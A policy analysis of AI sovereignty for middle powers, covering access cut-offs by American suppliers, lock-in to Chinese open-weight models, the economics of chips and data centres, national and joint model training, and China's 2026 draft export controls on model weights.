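Users of open models kept their access, since nobody could switch off a copy of DeepSeek V4 on a ministry's own servers. But Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, puts V4 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March. A Claude customer who fell back on Opus 4.8 probably still had the stronger model during those 19 days. The open model's advantage is protection against a future directive, which could cover a closed model that hospitals have relied on for a year but would not reach the ministry's copy.

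That protection requires both the weights and machines that nobody else can switch off. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) warns that housing American services in French data centres would not prevent a cut-off, since the supplier could still disable them. Renting an open model from an American cloud company gives less security, because the US government could order the company to stop providing it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Public bodies can also lose permission to use models they already hold, as when Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

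The US government could restrict access again. The commerce secretary wrote in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it to a small group of approved partners first. Foreign customers may therefore face late access to new models more often than sudden loss of access, and holding the weights of an older model does little to help with delays.

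Buyers reacted in different ways. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American firms offering open-weight models, Tom's Hardware reports. Gordon notes that Japan considered turning to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would protect it from trouble at Anthropic but not from another American order. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* argues that European companies still mostly choose American suppliers. Its example, a partnership between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, dates from May, before the suspension, so it cannot show whether that changed companies' minds.

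Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held five days after the suspension, expects most countries both to negotiate secure access to foreign models and to build some capacity at home in case that access fails. Workshop participants thought that even countries well served by open models would want the best closed ones for a few demanding purposes. For those competitive uses, an open model is a less capable backup, and a buyer has to decide in advance which work could continue on it.

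### Vertical lock-in

The companies that sought backups in June often found Chinese models, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so they may have exchanged one dependence for another. Lock-in occurs when changing supplier is so expensive that the supplier can dictate terms, and it can arise in two ways with open-weight models. Vertical lock-in ties a buyer to the cloud services and chips of the model's developer. Horizontal lock-in occurs when a buyer's applications come to depend on one family of models.

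Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that China is deliberately building vertical lock-in. Alibaba gives away Qwen and earns money from Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan on its products. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, which consisted of DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States.

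DeepSeek is also helping to fit models to Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model that used a number format it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese-made chips. When V4 came out in 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. If the most popular open models one day run best on Chinese hardware, buyers will have a reason to choose that hardware.

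Sharma compares this with the spread of Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2006 the manufacturer ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, and subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia had to divide the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. The United States also let Huawei in, and Congress initially set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

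The comparison with Huawei's networks is weaker for models, as Sharma partly accepts, because models are easier to move. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Users can leave Alibaba Cloud and take Qwen with them, which nobody could do with a Huawei network. The Malaysian plan would have tied the country to Huawei through the chips it bought, but DeepSeek's weights would also have run on other chips.

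American companies do much the same. Ukraine took Google's model along with Google's cloud and computers for the first stage of training. Sharma names Nvidia as the American firm most willing to help governments build their own AI, because it wants to sell them chips. Sharma thinks the Chinese version differs because the state finances the chips and data centres and uses them to pursue a national strategy. That is a good reason for a foreign ministry to worry, but a buyer can protect itself the same way in either case. Before signing a contract, the buyer should run the model on a second cloud and a second make of chip, and measure how long the move takes.

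### Horizontal lock-in

Horizontal lock-in is harder to spot because it isn't written into any contract. Each application comes to depend on instructions tailored to one model, extra weights that work only with that model, and staff who know its weaknesses. Suppose a ministry has 200 applications and an engineer needs two weeks to retest and repair each one on a different model. Switching model families would then take 400 weeks, more than eight years of one person's work, even though the new model is free to download. Good automatic tests would greatly reduce that time, and a ministry without any would need longer.

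So far this dependence seems shallow. Sharma writes that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is still only a customer, and that South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Consensus Drift found that only one project in the Sovereign AI Index used Qwen before 2025, and that one more adopted it in each quarter of that year, including two in Thailand. At that pace, Chinese weights would supply about 25% of new national models by the end of 2027, leaving governments with plenty of alternatives.

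Companies may be further along in becoming dependent on particular models. By late 2025 most new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones, and most of their makers have no government programme to pay for a second version. TechRepublic quotes a critic who says British customers of closed American services have built up the same kind of dependence through years of shortcuts in their software, incompatible systems and fees for moving data out. Open weights remove the fees but don't fix the shortcuts in customers' software.

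Chatham House concludes that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for a middle power than relying on foreign closed ones, though it may still be a dependence. The cheapest protection is to keep training data and tests in a form that works with any model, and to use a second model from another country for at least some of the work. If a supplier then changes its terms, the buyer faces a few months of repairs. Neither measure helps if several developers stop publishing weights at the same time. Both Meta, whose Llama was the most common base in the index, and Alibaba have signalled that they may keep more of their future models closed.

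## Open models compared with compute and data centres

A ministry that keeps an open model as a backup still needs machines to run it on, and many governments have bought the machines first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) observes that national AI strategies have concentrated on hardware and paid too little attention to openness, although it considers both sound long-term bets. The four possible investments differ a great deal in cost, lifespan and what remains if the plan fails.

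| Investment | Typical cost | Useful life | Resale value | Foreign dependence | Skills it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | About $1 billion for a leading model in 2026, far less for a small one | Months near the top, years for threshold uses | None once the weights are free | Chips | Building a model from raw text |
| Adaptation | Tens of millions for a national programme | Until a better general model arrives; data and tests last longer | Almost none | Base models and chips | Fine-tuning, testing, hosting |
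| Shared tools, data and standards | Millions to hundreds of millions | Many years, with upkeep | None | Low | Software and data engineering |
| Compute | Billions | Chips three to nine years (disputed), buildings 11 to 25 | High in 2026 | Chip makers and their governments | Running data centres |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the largest training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

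Shared tools and data can stay useful longest for the money spent. Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that began in French public research, still gets 150 million downloads a month, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The Protein Data Bank, a shared collection of protein structures, made Google DeepMind's AlphaFold possible. Both need maintenance, and Germany funds this kind of work through its Sovereign Tech Agency. But a public tool can become obsolete quickly. The British government built Redbox to analyse complex documents, found that most staff only wanted secure access to a chatbot, and retired it once commercial products had improved.

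### How long AI chips stay useful

Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. A $600 million cluster costs $100 million a year over six years, or $200 million over three. Whether compute is a good investment therefore depends heavily on how long the chips last.

GPUs physically last longer than most people in this debate assume. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google and Microsoft kept older Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years and retired them while they still worked. Operators at one American research cluster replaced 0.36 per cent of their A100 chips a year and 0.82 per cent of their H100s, though the H100 rate is based on only 146 days of data.

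Companies assume shorter lives in their accounts, and their assumptions differ. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of their servers from three or four years to six in the early 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. In January 2025 Amazon went back to five years for some of them, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon had also written off about $920 million in late 2024 on equipment it retired early. It blamed the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta instead lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which cut its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, by Hudson Labs' figures.

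Investors care more about economic life, which ends when a chip no longer earns enough to cover its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. The analyst Brightman, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI hardware has a much shorter economic life than the five or six years companies assume in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry puts it at two to three years. He estimated that using the shorter figure would cut the big cloud companies' reported profits by more than $176 billion over several years, according to National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers use a figure of four to six years, based on experience. In autumn 2026 its co-founder Jensen Huang said the cycle was probably eight years or more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*.

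So far, rents have not supported Burry's view. A chip's rent normally falls as newer chips arrive, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that by October 2026 every chip it tracked rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than a steady six-year decline would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The rent for Nvidia's H200 had risen 160 per cent since January, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Nvidia told investors that customers renewing long rentals of its older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

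Nvidia sells chips and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, so both gain if buyers believe chips keep their value. The rents are also better evidence of a chip shortage than of long chip lifespans. If supply catches up with demand, the oldest chips will probably lose their value first, because they use the most electricity per token.

The shortage may already be easing. In late November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its AI data centres, had cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly did not plan to keep. It offered them at around $5 an hour when the going rate was $6.53, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX,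 had said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably stay and might want more. The analyst firm New Street Research argues that SpaceX merely brought small customers closer to the rates that large ones already paid, and doesn't see a collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

Even current rents are hard to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renting an H100 in mid-October cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. A government that used advertised prices to forecast its rental income could overestimate it by more than a quarter.

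### How long a model stays ahead

A model doesn't wear out, but newer ones overtake it within months. Moonshot AI released at least six versions of Kimi between July 2025 and November 2026. If a country had built a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, that model would have been 15 points behind Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's index thirteen months later. That is about twice the gap between the best open and closed models.

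If a model costs $100 million to train and remains the best choice for six months, it costs about $17 million a month. The same sum spent on chips that last five years comes to about $1.7 million a month. This comparison overstates the monthly cost of a model that does threshold work, since a tax office can go on sorting letters with it for years. But the tax office could usually have downloaded a similar model for free.

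Chips keep their value because they can run whatever model comes next, and their owner can also sell them. Multiplayer.it reports that, according to the market tracker Silicon Data, used B200 chips were selling in autumn 2026 for 158 per cent of their original price. Nobody will pay for a copy of weights that anyone can download. As with an adapted model, only the data and the team keep their value.

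### Public budgets, power and buildings

In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, which included a goal of €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The European Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026. The programme now offers up to €10 billion in EU and national money for up to seven sites and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At that rate they would spend the equivalent of the programme's public money in about six days. Even with the private money, the programme would equal about 5 per cent of their spending that year.

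The figures show that a middle power can't outbid the American companies for chips, but it may still have enough for its own purposes. Those companies build for customers all over the world, while a public programme may only need to serve its own researchers, hospitals and ministries.

Besides money, data centres need land, energy and water, which the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain call critical constraints, according to Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026). The British trade body UKAI also cites high energy costs, weak grid connections and complicated planning rules. Microsoft's capital spending in one quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, $5.5 billion below its forecast, because some partners delivered data centres late, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

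The parts of a data centre also last for very different lengths of time. Microsoft now expects to use its buildings for 25 years instead of 15, although a 2024 study by the Uptime Institute put the average life of a data centre at 11.3 years. Both figures exceed the five or six years that most companies allow for the chips inside. A site with planning permission and a strong grid connection can house several generations of chips, whoever makes them. For a government with little money, preparing sites and power lines may therefore be a safer use of public funds than buying chips.

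### Why chips and models need each other

Chips and models are complements, meaning each is worth more to a buyer who also has the other. Open weights are useless without chips, while a data centre without models or skilled users can still earn money, mostly as rent. A government that owned a thousand H100s and rented them all out around the clock at the October price of $2.74 an hour each would take in about $24 million a year, before paying for electricity and staff. Its tenants would keep the models, the skills and the profits from whatever they built.

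Abecassis and colleagues warn that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Governments can also rely too heavily on compute, on a smaller scale. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that without measures to create demand, public support gives firms temporary access to technology but builds no lasting capacity. Public services then buy from established technology companies, and local firms never find the first customers they need to grow. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) recommends connecting public compute with open-source models and with institutions that will use them.

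Additional spending does the most good where it relieves a shortage. More chips will help university researchers who wait weeks for a turn on the national supercomputer, but a ministry whose servers are idle most of the time needs engineers who can turn an open model into a service that people use.

Japan is trying to fund models and compute together. Its Noetra project, whose 44 investors include MUFG Bank, is developing models for robots and factories, according to Brookings, and will train them on a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The public compute therefore has a user and a purpose before its data centre is built. The project can also draw on production data from Japanese industry that foreign developers can't easily obtain.

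### When public compute is a safe purchase

A buyer can estimate how long a chip takes to pay for itself:

months to pay back = price of the chip ÷ monthly rent after running costs

Servers with Nvidia's B300, the newest Blackwell chip, sell for about $600,000 outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If a server holds the usual eight chips, that is $75,000 per chip. Rented at $10 to $12 an hour, a chip in constant use earns that back in nine or ten months. At $3 an hour it would take almost three years, about as long as Burry thinks the chip stays useful. Electricity, staff, buildings and idle hours lengthen these periods.

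On these numbers, compute that was ready to rent in November 2026 was a safe purchase, but nobody can predict the rents that a public data centre opening in 2028 will face. Tomasz Tunguz of the venture firm Theory Ventures told Observer that nobody knows how long the present pricing power will last. The risk of oversupply therefore falls mainly on programmes that take years to build. A government can reduce it by installing chips in stages and by relying on demand from its own researchers and public services before demand from tenants.

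Dependence on one large customer adds to the risk. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If one contract lapsed, SpaceX would need to find new customers for 50,000 chips. A national cloud with one large foreign customer would have the same problem and less money to cover the loss.

**A change in AI methods** could reduce demand for chips if a new method needs much less computing for the same answer. So far the opposite has happened. Nvidia told investors that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May 2026, yet chip rents rose because people used far more tokens. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, argues that a chip becomes more valuable when it produces more useful output per hour, according to Multiplayer.it. That holds only as long as customers keep finding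 new uses for cheap answers.

The other danger is that a different type of chip does the work better. Google already sells access to its own processors, and Lior Prosor of the venture fund Deep33 told Observer that Nvidia might lose part of the market for inference chips. General-purpose chips are the safer choice for a public buyer because they can run many kinds of model. Specialised inference chips may be cheaper to run, but they are more likely to become unsuitable if model designs change.

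**Foreign control** is the hardest risk to avoid, because a country can own the building and the chips without being free to use them as it likes. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. The instruction was verbal and applies only to new deals, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. One Singapore-based group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. American export rules have also contributed to spare capacity in some Asian markets, according to CafeF. A public data centre in South-East Asia that planned to rely on Chinese tenants could therefore lose its income because of a decision by the US government or Nvidia.

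Noetra's chips will come under American jurisdiction in the same way. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy chips jointly, stockpile them, support their own chip makers and hold open models in reserve, but it concedes that none of this would close the compute gap. A foreign-owned data centre gives the host country even less control, though it may bring construction jobs and faster services.

### Whether a country should train its own model

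The Tony Blair Institute calls training a national model from scratch a poor use of public money in most cases. Matching the best models takes billions of dollars of compute, scarce engineers and continuous research. A government-led project would "almost certainly lag behind frontier capabilities within months", and the money could instead pay for data, tools or support for domestic companies. The country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The institute adds that European attempts to build technology from scratch don't have a strong record.

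Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* replies with a deliberately strong case for national models. Its writer joined the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" was not worth the taxpayers' money, and still has sympathy for that view. But the paper argues that middle powers can rely neither on American closed models nor on a lasting supply of strong open ones. It therefore proposes that a state-backed laboratory build a model good enough to fall back on, without trying to beat the American companies. Domestic firms and security services could build on this model, and a better fallback would give the country more bargaining power over the price of American ones.

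The institute's argument about lag doesn't refute the case for a national model as a fallback, because a fallback can be months behind the leading models and still do its job. A stronger objection is that a downloaded open model can serve as the same fallback at almost no cost. A national model adds something only if developers stop releasing good open weights, or if a defence ministry doesn't trust weights that others trained.

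The two sides also agree about skills more than they seem to. The institute writes that what matters for middle powers is the capacity to build models, including from scratch if necessary. The Tony Blair Institute has since proposed a national open-source AI laboratory for Britain. They still disagree about how a country acquires that capacity. Fine-tuning teaches a team to prepare data, test a model and run it, but not to choose a model's design or keep thousands of chips working together for weeks on the first stage of training.

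A team can learn much of how to train models by working on a smaller one, such as Arcee AI's or even Ai2's tiny Olmicro. This can cost less than training a leading model, so a government can decide against building a national rival to GPT-6 and still pay for some training from scratch.

### The Korean steel precedent

Features and Targets argues that countries learn by building, and uses POSCO, the Pohang Iron and Steel Company, as an example. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to put machinery before steel. The country had no iron ore reserves, its home market was small, and the largest market nearby already bought from Japan's Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to POSCO, but South Korea went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and in 1985 POSCO's costs were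 below Nippon Steel's and two thirds below those of US Steel.

The newsletter concludes that a country can create a comparative advantage in an activity, or become relatively good at it, by investing in it for long enough. POSCO is good evidence for this because it shows that expert advice based on a country's present strengths can be wrong, and that skills grow with practice.

But the analogy is weak in other respects. Brightman notes that companies wrote off steel mills over 40 to 45 years, so POSCO could spend twelve years learning on equipment that stayed useful. A laboratory has to pay for a new model every year or so to keep its place. POSCO could also win customers with lower costs because its rivals charged for steel, but nobody can undercut free weights. Brookings thinks that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

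The newsletter's plan also differs from POSCO's path, because POSCO overtook the leader while the proposed laboratories would deliberately stay behind the American companies. A single success is weak evidence about the odds, since state steel mills that lost money get less attention. A national fallback is easier to justify as a defence expense, which isn't expected to make a profit, than as industrial policy.

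### Apertus and the Korean models

Switzerland's fully open national model, Apertus, appeared in September 2025. It writes "ss" where Germans would write "ß", according to *Governments are spending billions on their own ‘sovereign’ AI technologies*. Taylor and Tan, two advocates of public AI, write in the Taipei Times that computing centres and cloud companies in several countries share the work of answering its users' requests. The participants include the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and a site in Norway.

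Apertus shows that a small country can train a complete, open model and that institutions abroad will help run it for free. It is much less clear whether many people prefer it to Qwen or GPT. Taylor and Tan themselves write that middle powers still have to close the gap with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released the same year as Apertus. The strongest reason to fund a model like this is that researchers can inspect everything that went into it, which neither GPT-5 nor Qwen allows.

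South Korea has gone further by giving public support to several competing groups of companies through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 South Korea had eight models on the list, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The ministry has a stake in these figures, and a place on the list doesn't make a model competitive. Brookings says the Korean models are not on par with the best American and Chinese ones.

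Still, South Korea produced eight notable models in a year with far fewer resources, which is better evidence for learning by building than POSCO is. South Korea already had large memory-chip makers, telecoms firms and electronics companies, so a country without them shouldn't expect to do as well.

### Sharing the cost of training

Countries that can't afford to keep up alone might manage it together. *A Blueprint* and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* both argue that countries gain by sharing the cost of training, which stays the same however many people use the model, but save little by sharing inference. The second compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Ten countries could pay for the writing together, and each could then print the copies it needs on its own machines.

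Based on projections by Abecassis and colleagues, one leading training run a year from 2026 to 2028 would cost $10.5 billion in total, or about $1 billion for each of ten members. The largest cluster of 2028 would cost another $20.6 billion, almost twice the EU's public funding for gigafactories. These figures understate the total cost because, according to the memo, a country needs continuous research to stay at the frontier. Leicht estimated that a joint attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. The training projections also date from 2025, and actual training may cost more.

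Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership wouldn't have to match American spending, since DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with much less. They also expect the partnership to draw on talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who left home for California, and the figure doesn't show how many of them a partnership could bring back.

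Taylor and Tan propose an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft manufacturer that European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. An international laboratory with public and private funding would carry out the expensive first stage of training for a family of open base models. National laboratories and companies such as Mistral could then move up to 70 per cent of the money they spend on that stage to specialised models and products. This would avoid much duplicated work, since many national projects now repeat the same first stage.

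Airbus sells aircraft and uses the income to help fund its next design. The proposed laboratory would give its models away, so its members would have to agree on new contributions for every generation. Brookings describes how EU member states already compete over who will host the compute, whose company will lead and who will pay. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that governments can fund shared research for decades, but unlike an AI laboratory, it has no rivals releasing better technology every few months.

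Features and Targets favours starting with national laboratories that cooperate informally and could merge later, because coordination is difficult, as is agreeing on who gets the benefits. Work could start sooner this way, but most of the savings would be lost until the laboratories merged. Brookings proposes pooling only what needs scale, such as major training runs, testing and some datasets, and leaving applications to each country. It would also let members adapt an American or Chinese open model wherever that is secure and cheaper, so the partnership would train its own model only for uses that no available open model can serve.

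## How the supply of open weights can stop

A group of countries that trains its own model only where no open one will do, a ministry that adapts Qwen, and a start-up that rents Kimi from a host all depend on a small number of developers, most of them Chinese, to keep publishing open weights. The Atlantic Council notes that the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese labs since 2025. These labs can stop publishing weights whenever they like, and the Chinese government can make them stop.

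### Why developers give weights away

Publishing weights lets competitors sell a model they didn't pay to train. The developer therefore has to gain something else from publishing, and that gain can disappear.

A developer that trails the leaders can gain users by publishing its weights. Few foreign companies will send their data to an unfamiliar firm in Beijing to get a second-best model, but many will download its weights and try them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, the director of product at Z.ai, who said in November 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now" for people to use its models. This reason to publish weights disappears once people would pay for the model without them. Moonshot AI may be approaching that point. Its Kimi K3 ranked among the world's four best models in July 2026, and the licence was the company's first to make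 large hosts negotiate. But Moonshot still published the weights, and Alibaba, which used to keep its flagship Max models closed, promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max while describing it as second only to Claude Fable 5. Catching up hasn't yet made the Chinese developers close their models, perhaps because they are competing with one another for the same users.

American restrictions have also brought users to Chinese open-weight models. The day after Washington restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download across any border, according to Lawfare. Z.ai would lose that selling point if Beijing restricted exports too.

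Companies that sell cloud services or chips, as Alibaba does, give away models to attract customers for those products. But a firm that runs Alibaba's Qwen models on Amazon's servers pays Alibaba nothing. If too many users do that, or if selling access to the models would earn more than the extra sales those models bring in, the company has a reason to stop releasing weights.

The Chinese government encourages the open release of AI models, but it could withdraw this support if it decides that they have become too valuable or too dangerous to give away. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source. In the same speech he warned about the speed of AI progress and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). China has restricted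 exports it once allowed freely, including gallium, germanium, antimony and rare-earth processing technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely*. Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models when dissidents start using them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that this is unlikely, because identity checks and surveillance already give officials enough control over what reaches the public.

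American limits on chip sales to China may also encourage open release. A developer with too few chips can't serve customers all over the world, but those customers can run published weights on their own machines. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link by counting forks on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in order to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, and the difference was largest around export controls on chips. This is an association, and it measures interest in open projects rather than companies' reasons for publishing. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*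 also describes open weights as a hedge against the American controls.

If chip shortages do encourage open release, looser American chip export controls could reduce the supply of open weights, because Moonshot AI could serve all its users itself if it had plenty of chips. Much tighter controls would also reduce the supply, by making the next model too hard to train.

### Meta's two reversals

A developer can stop releasing open weights without a government order. Meta's Llama was for years the best-known American family of open-weight models and the most common base for national language models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model, as Axios reported, but in August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights.

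Governments that had built on Llama kept the models they had, but they had no new Llama to move to. Muse Glimmer came four months later and belongs to a different family, so a team that had fine-tuned Llama would have to retrain. Meta's users had no say in either decision. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a chief reason developers prefer Chinese models is that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around the next one.

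Llama's users could switch to other open-weight models because Google, Mistral and Alibaba were still publishing them. A government can cause several developers to stop at once, which would be harder to cope with.

### China's draft of 16 October 2026

In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models. The ideas included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Wire China reports that the options also included barring public release.

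On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

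The entry that matters most for open weights covers the core technology of large models. This means the weights, important checkpoints, source code, the design of the model, and methods for faster training and inference. A developer would need a licence if its model met any one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models over it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | None |
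| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Global top ten on some measure at the time of export | Unclear, possibly many |

The list of models comes from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, which gives the fullest account of the tests. ChinaTalk traces the compute threshold to a 2023 order by President Biden, and California uses the same figure. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so this test will matter only when Chinese developers get many more chips.

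Counting operations instead of parameters would make the best Chinese models look weaker than they are, because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts models, which use few of their parameters at a time. The size test already matters because the largest models are growing, although a developer could avoid the licence by staying just below 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

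The ranking test is the vaguest of the three. It counts public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms, which can rank models on overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls worldwide, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify because many people use it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a likelier candidate, since it beat the best American models on one hacking benchmark.

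To be restricted, a model must also rank in the top ten at the time of export, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. A developer could therefore keep a small but very good model closed until newer ones had pushed it out of the top ten, and then publish it. Foreign users would get the same model later, so the lag would grow even though nobody had forbidden its release.

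The Straits Times describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information that could endanger national security, the economy or social stability if it leaked. The two law firms instead treat the use of important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence, with exceptions for data that anyone can obtain legally and, under further conditions, for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material. If they are right, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence regardless of its training data.

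### What the draft leaves free

How a foreign customer gets to use a model matters as much as the model itself:

| How the foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No licence |
| A light version on the customer's own device | No licence |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On servers abroad that somebody else owns | Licence |
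| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading weights from a new open release | Licence, possibly automatic |

Kimi K3 will therefore stay available, because Moonshot AI published its weights in July. The supply of future models of that size is less certain. The ministry says it will offer open-source exports an "automatic authorisation", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on this before the final list and its procedures take effect. If approval is automatic, open releases will continue with some extra paperwork, but if officials can refuse or delay it, every leading Chinese open model will need their permission.

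Since 16 October, and until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The duty also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no such duty in earlier revisions of the list and thinks the ministry wants data before it decides what to license. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases, since anyone can download published weights without signing anything.

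The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar deal would need an export licence.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the changes as a proposal, with only the duty to register in force, and Akin did the same on 20 November.

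### Does Beijing want to sell access and keep the weights?

One reading is that Beijing wants to keep the technology at home while Chinese companies sell access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that treating services and weights differently could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep growing abroad while the government oversees technology transfers. The biomedical part of the draft similarly separates reusable platforms from the products companies make with them, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). If this reading is right, China would sell AI much as the United States does now, and foreign users would lose the main advantage of Chinese models, their open weights.

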